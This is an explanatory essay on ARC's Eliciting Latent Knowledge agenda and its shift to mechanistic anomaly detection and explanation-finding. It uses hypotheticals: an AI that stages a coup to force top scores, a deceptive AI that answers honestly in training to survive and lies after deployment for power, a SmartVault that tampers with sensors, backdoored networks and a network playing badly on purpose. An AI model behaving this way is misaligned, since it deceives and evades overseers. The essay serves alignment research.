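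Even a complete solution to ELK would be only part of a larger plan. Christiano and colleagues illustrate the plan with Cakey, an imaginary AI that learns by baking cakes and receiving scores from 1 to 10, and eventually launches a coup to force people to give every cake a 10. They want to extract Cakey's skills and knowledge without training an AI to pursue high scores. ELK would connect Cakey's model of the world to things people care about, such as whether they are alive. People could then score predicted futures, and another AI could learn from those scores. Christiano and colleagues think ELK contains much of the difficulty of this plan, but they say that even carrying out the whole plan perfectly would leave a risk that an AI could behave well throughout training and seek power later.

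The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that its theoretical, worst-case approach may completely miss strategies that exploit structure in realistic models.

### Definitions fitted to the algorithm

Christiano and colleagues expect to wait until someone has solved ELK before defining knowledge formally, which creates a risk of circularity. A builder with a finished algorithm could choose a definition of knowledge to suit it. In the extreme case, the builder could define what a predictor knows as whatever the reporter reports. The theorem that the reporter reveals everything the predictor knows would then be trivially true.

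The clear cases rule out some definitions of knowledge, but they leave builders free to choose among definitions that differ on the disputed cases. A definition under which the human simulator reports everything the predictor knows in the swapped-diamond example would be inadmissible, because everyone already agrees that the predictor there knows about the swap. But suppose a builder's reporter answers correctly for all 700 clear plans and for 60 of the 200 disputed ones. The builder could look for a definition under which the predictor knows the answer for those 60 but not for the other 140. A rival whose reporter got 150 of the disputed plans right could do the same. If both found such definitions, each could prove that their reporter reveals everything the predictor knows, and the theorems would not show that the rival's reporter was much better.

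Mathematicians often change a definition after seeing where a theorem fails, sometimes legitimately. Euler's formula says that for a solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a picture frame with mitred corners gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. Restricting the formula to solids without holes excludes the frame, and this is legitimate because anyone can recognise a hole without knowing the formula. Similarly, someone who has never seen the algorithm should be able to apply a definition of knowledge to a new predictor.

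Christiano and colleagues reasonably defend waiting to write a definition, because they think it is much harder to predict exactly what people want from a solution before looking at a concrete situation that needs one. Working on a strategy may show which features of a predictor matter, and a definition written in advance might miss them. The builder can still reduce the risk of fitting the definition to the algorithm by publishing it before anyone tests it on a fresh set of disputed cases, and by reporting how the algorithm performs under rival definitions.

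### Reporting a fact or reaching the right verdict

These claims all assume that the reporter's job is to report what the predictor knows. If an owner cares only about rejecting bad plans, a false report that leads to the right decision would be good enough.

This question came up in an online discussion about whether ELK can handle knowledge that is buried in an enormous computation. A human can read only small pieces of such a computation, and different pieces may lead to different judgments. There may be no short proof that any one piece is the right one to read. One participant imagined that someone had put a screen in front of the camera and stolen the diamond. Would a strategy succeed if it never revealed this, but produced some other piece of the computation that made the human disapprove?

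The reply was that the human chooses which pieces to ask about, and the model should report what those pieces were, without inventing anything. This standard is stricter than reaching the right verdict. Having the human choose also helps because a model that chose the pieces itself could steer the human to either judgment using only genuine ones.

False reports can also do harm after the decision. If the reporter falsely reports that a fire will destroy the diamond, the owner will correctly reject the plan but may then spend the security budget on sprinklers. A reporter that flagged every plan as dangerous would be right about all 1,000 tampering plans but would make the SmartVault useless.

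Judging by verdicts is attractive partly because it could define success without the word "know". The requirement might be that the owner approves no plan that loses the diamond and still approves enough of the plans that protect it. But for the 100 plans about which the predictor is clearly ignorant, an honest reporter may have no way to warn the owner. The builder would then need an exception for losses the predictor didn't know about, and applying it would again require deciding what the predictor knew in the disputed cases.

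Christiano and colleagues' standard lies somewhere in between, because they would accept "by chance" as the reporter's explanation of something no human could understand. That answer may be false, so a solution to the narrow problem could not guarantee that all the reporter's answers are true.

### From knowledge to normal reasons

In 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) shifted almost entirely to *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which checks whether the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason instead of trying to find out what the model knows. ARC starts with a function *f*, which might measure how safe the diamond looks in the predictor's forecast, and a set of training cases in which *f* varies around its average, E[*f*]. For a new case *x*\*, the goal is to determine how much of the difference *f*(*x*\*) − E[*f*] comes from the mechanisms that explain the variation in training.

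An explanation of this kind refers to the model's weights and inputs. "Training rewarded accurate forecasts" doesn't qualify, though it is true, because it doesn't describe how the network computes them. For a predictor that simulates physics, the normal explanation might be that the camera picks up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. This explanation would fail even if a thief replaced the diamond with an atom-for-atom replica, because the thief would have greatly disturbed the arrangement before restoring it.

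The method allows for a little undetected tampering in the training data. The developers choose a small number ε that is larger than the share of tampered cases. A set of reasons is "plausibly good" if it explains at least 1 − ε of the training cases in which the diamond appears safe. The method then flags a new case if some plausibly good set fails to explain it.

Suppose ε is 1%, and whenever a diamond looks safe, one of three causes is responsible. These causes occur in different proportions in two invented training sets.

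| Why the diamond appears safe | Training set A | Training set B |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to take it | 97% | 99.3% |
| The SmartVault stops a thief | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| Someone tampers with the sensors | 0.5% | 0.3% |

With either training set, a plausibly good set of reasons can leave out tampering, so the method flags any plan that relies on tampering. A plausibly good set has to include stopping a thief in A, because the other two causes account for only 97.5% of cases, but not in B, where they account for 99.6%. The method would therefore accept a plan that stops a thief if it learned from A, but flag the same plan if it learned from B.

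### Unclear reasons

The Alignment Research Center regards this kind of false alarm as a severe problem, because the owner wants clever new defences. A commenter on its post argued that important cases typically involve wanting to do things for unusual reasons. The disagreement is partly about what "the same reason" means. If the thief brings a new type of drill and the SmartVault jams it, one person might say the diamond is safe for the usual reason, since the SmartVault stopped the thief, while another might say that jamming this drill is new. Researchers who have worked on the problem disagree about how unusual a harmless event would have to be to set off an alarm, and they can't settle it without a working algorithm.

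A deceptive AI raises the same difficulty. Suppose an AI answers honestly in training because it wants to survive, and lies after deployment because lying will bring it more power. The Alignment Research Center hopes to tell the honest answers from the lies because the answers vary with the AI's beliefs in training and with its strategy after deployment. But on a broader description, the AI gives both kinds of answer for the same reason, which is to gain power.

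ARC has looked for better ways to draw the line, including one that uses several sensors. If the camera and a pressure plate both indicate that the diamond is safe, the method can check where their causal histories meet. The histories meet at the diamond if nobody came or if the SmartVault stopped a thief with a defence it had never used before, but not if someone tampered with both sensors.

Another idea is to look for contradictions, which half-finished tampering tends to produce. If the SmartVault fakes only one of two camera feeds, one will show a diamond and the other an empty pedestal. If it carries out only half of an honest defence, the thief may get the diamond, but the cameras will agree. This test fails when the thief is tampering too. If an honest SmartVault defended only half of the cameras, the thief could fake the rest, and the SmartVault's plan would look like tampering.

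In some settings "anomaly" has an exact meaning. For example, researchers can plant a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that makes a network misbehave, and then test whether a method recognises inputs that set it off. The Alignment Research Center suggests making the defender commit to a method before an attacker chooses the backdoor, which stops the defender from fitting the method to the case. In 2025, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* tested many detectors that used the internal features of language models. The detectors separated anomalous cases from normal ones very well on some tasks.

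ARC's theorists have often assumed that people have a slow AI they trust and a faster one they don't. An anomaly is then a case in which the fast AI's answer differs from the one the slow AI would have given. This definition removes the vagueness but leaves most of the technical problem, which is very hard. For example, the slow AI might be a program that plays chess by following every line of play to the end, and the fast one a neural network that usually chooses the same moves. Nobody knows how to match the network's internal activity to parts of the exhaustive search in order to catch the network playing badly on purpose.

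### ARC's programme in 2025 and 2026

A theorem about normal reasons would depend on a definition of "explanation", just as a theorem about ELK depends on a definition of "know". In 2022 the Alignment Research Center said it had no adequate definition of "explanation" but was working on one. It also saw a candidate in *causal scrubbing*, Redwood Research's method for testing explanations of a network's behaviour.

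In 2025, according to *Competing with sampling*, ARC reorganised its work around a more concrete goal, which is to understand a network's outputs better than random sampling allows. Its central conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*, is that for any type of network and any desired precision, some method of analysing the network does at least as well as running it on random inputs. The claim is about averages over random networks of that type, not the worst case. For trained networks, ARC expects to need extra information about the structure training has given them.

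An ARC researcher, giving a personal view in 2026, describes how this might lead to safe AI. Developers would estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe, then train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. The researcher admits that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic", its word for the kind of analysis it wants. The working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

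Vagueness does less damage here than in ELK because the method produces a numerical estimate. If a behaviour is common, anyone can check the estimate by running the network many times. That check isn't practical for very rare catastrophes, so people would have to trust the method. They would also need an exact rule for scoring outcomes, which the researcher considers the most neglected part of the agenda. The rule would have to handle unclear facts, such as whether someone counts as healthy, but not unclear knowledge, since a catastrophe counts whether or not the model knew about it.

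Most cryptographers believe that scrambling as thorough as Ciphertext's is possible. The programme's possible answer to scrambled predictors is for ARC to watch all of training and record each new structure as it appears in the weights. For Ciphertext, that might mean noticing the key before training had hidden it. The researcher calls many of the ideas about structure half-baked and says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type.

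Christiano describes the programme in *Returning to ARC* as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding such explanations for neural networks is tractable, to which he gives less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the programme fails, he sees a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

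Mechanistic anomaly detection is now an optional part of the programme and mostly set aside for now. Christiano still believes that explanations will help developers train models according to the causes of what they observe, but says ARC has done little work on this recently because finding explanations at all is probably the bottleneck. The researcher who wrote the 2026 account can't say how anomaly detection would work, though many colleagues remain optimistic. Nobody has yet turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, so there is not even a single-definition theorem to try to prove for the question about normal reasons.
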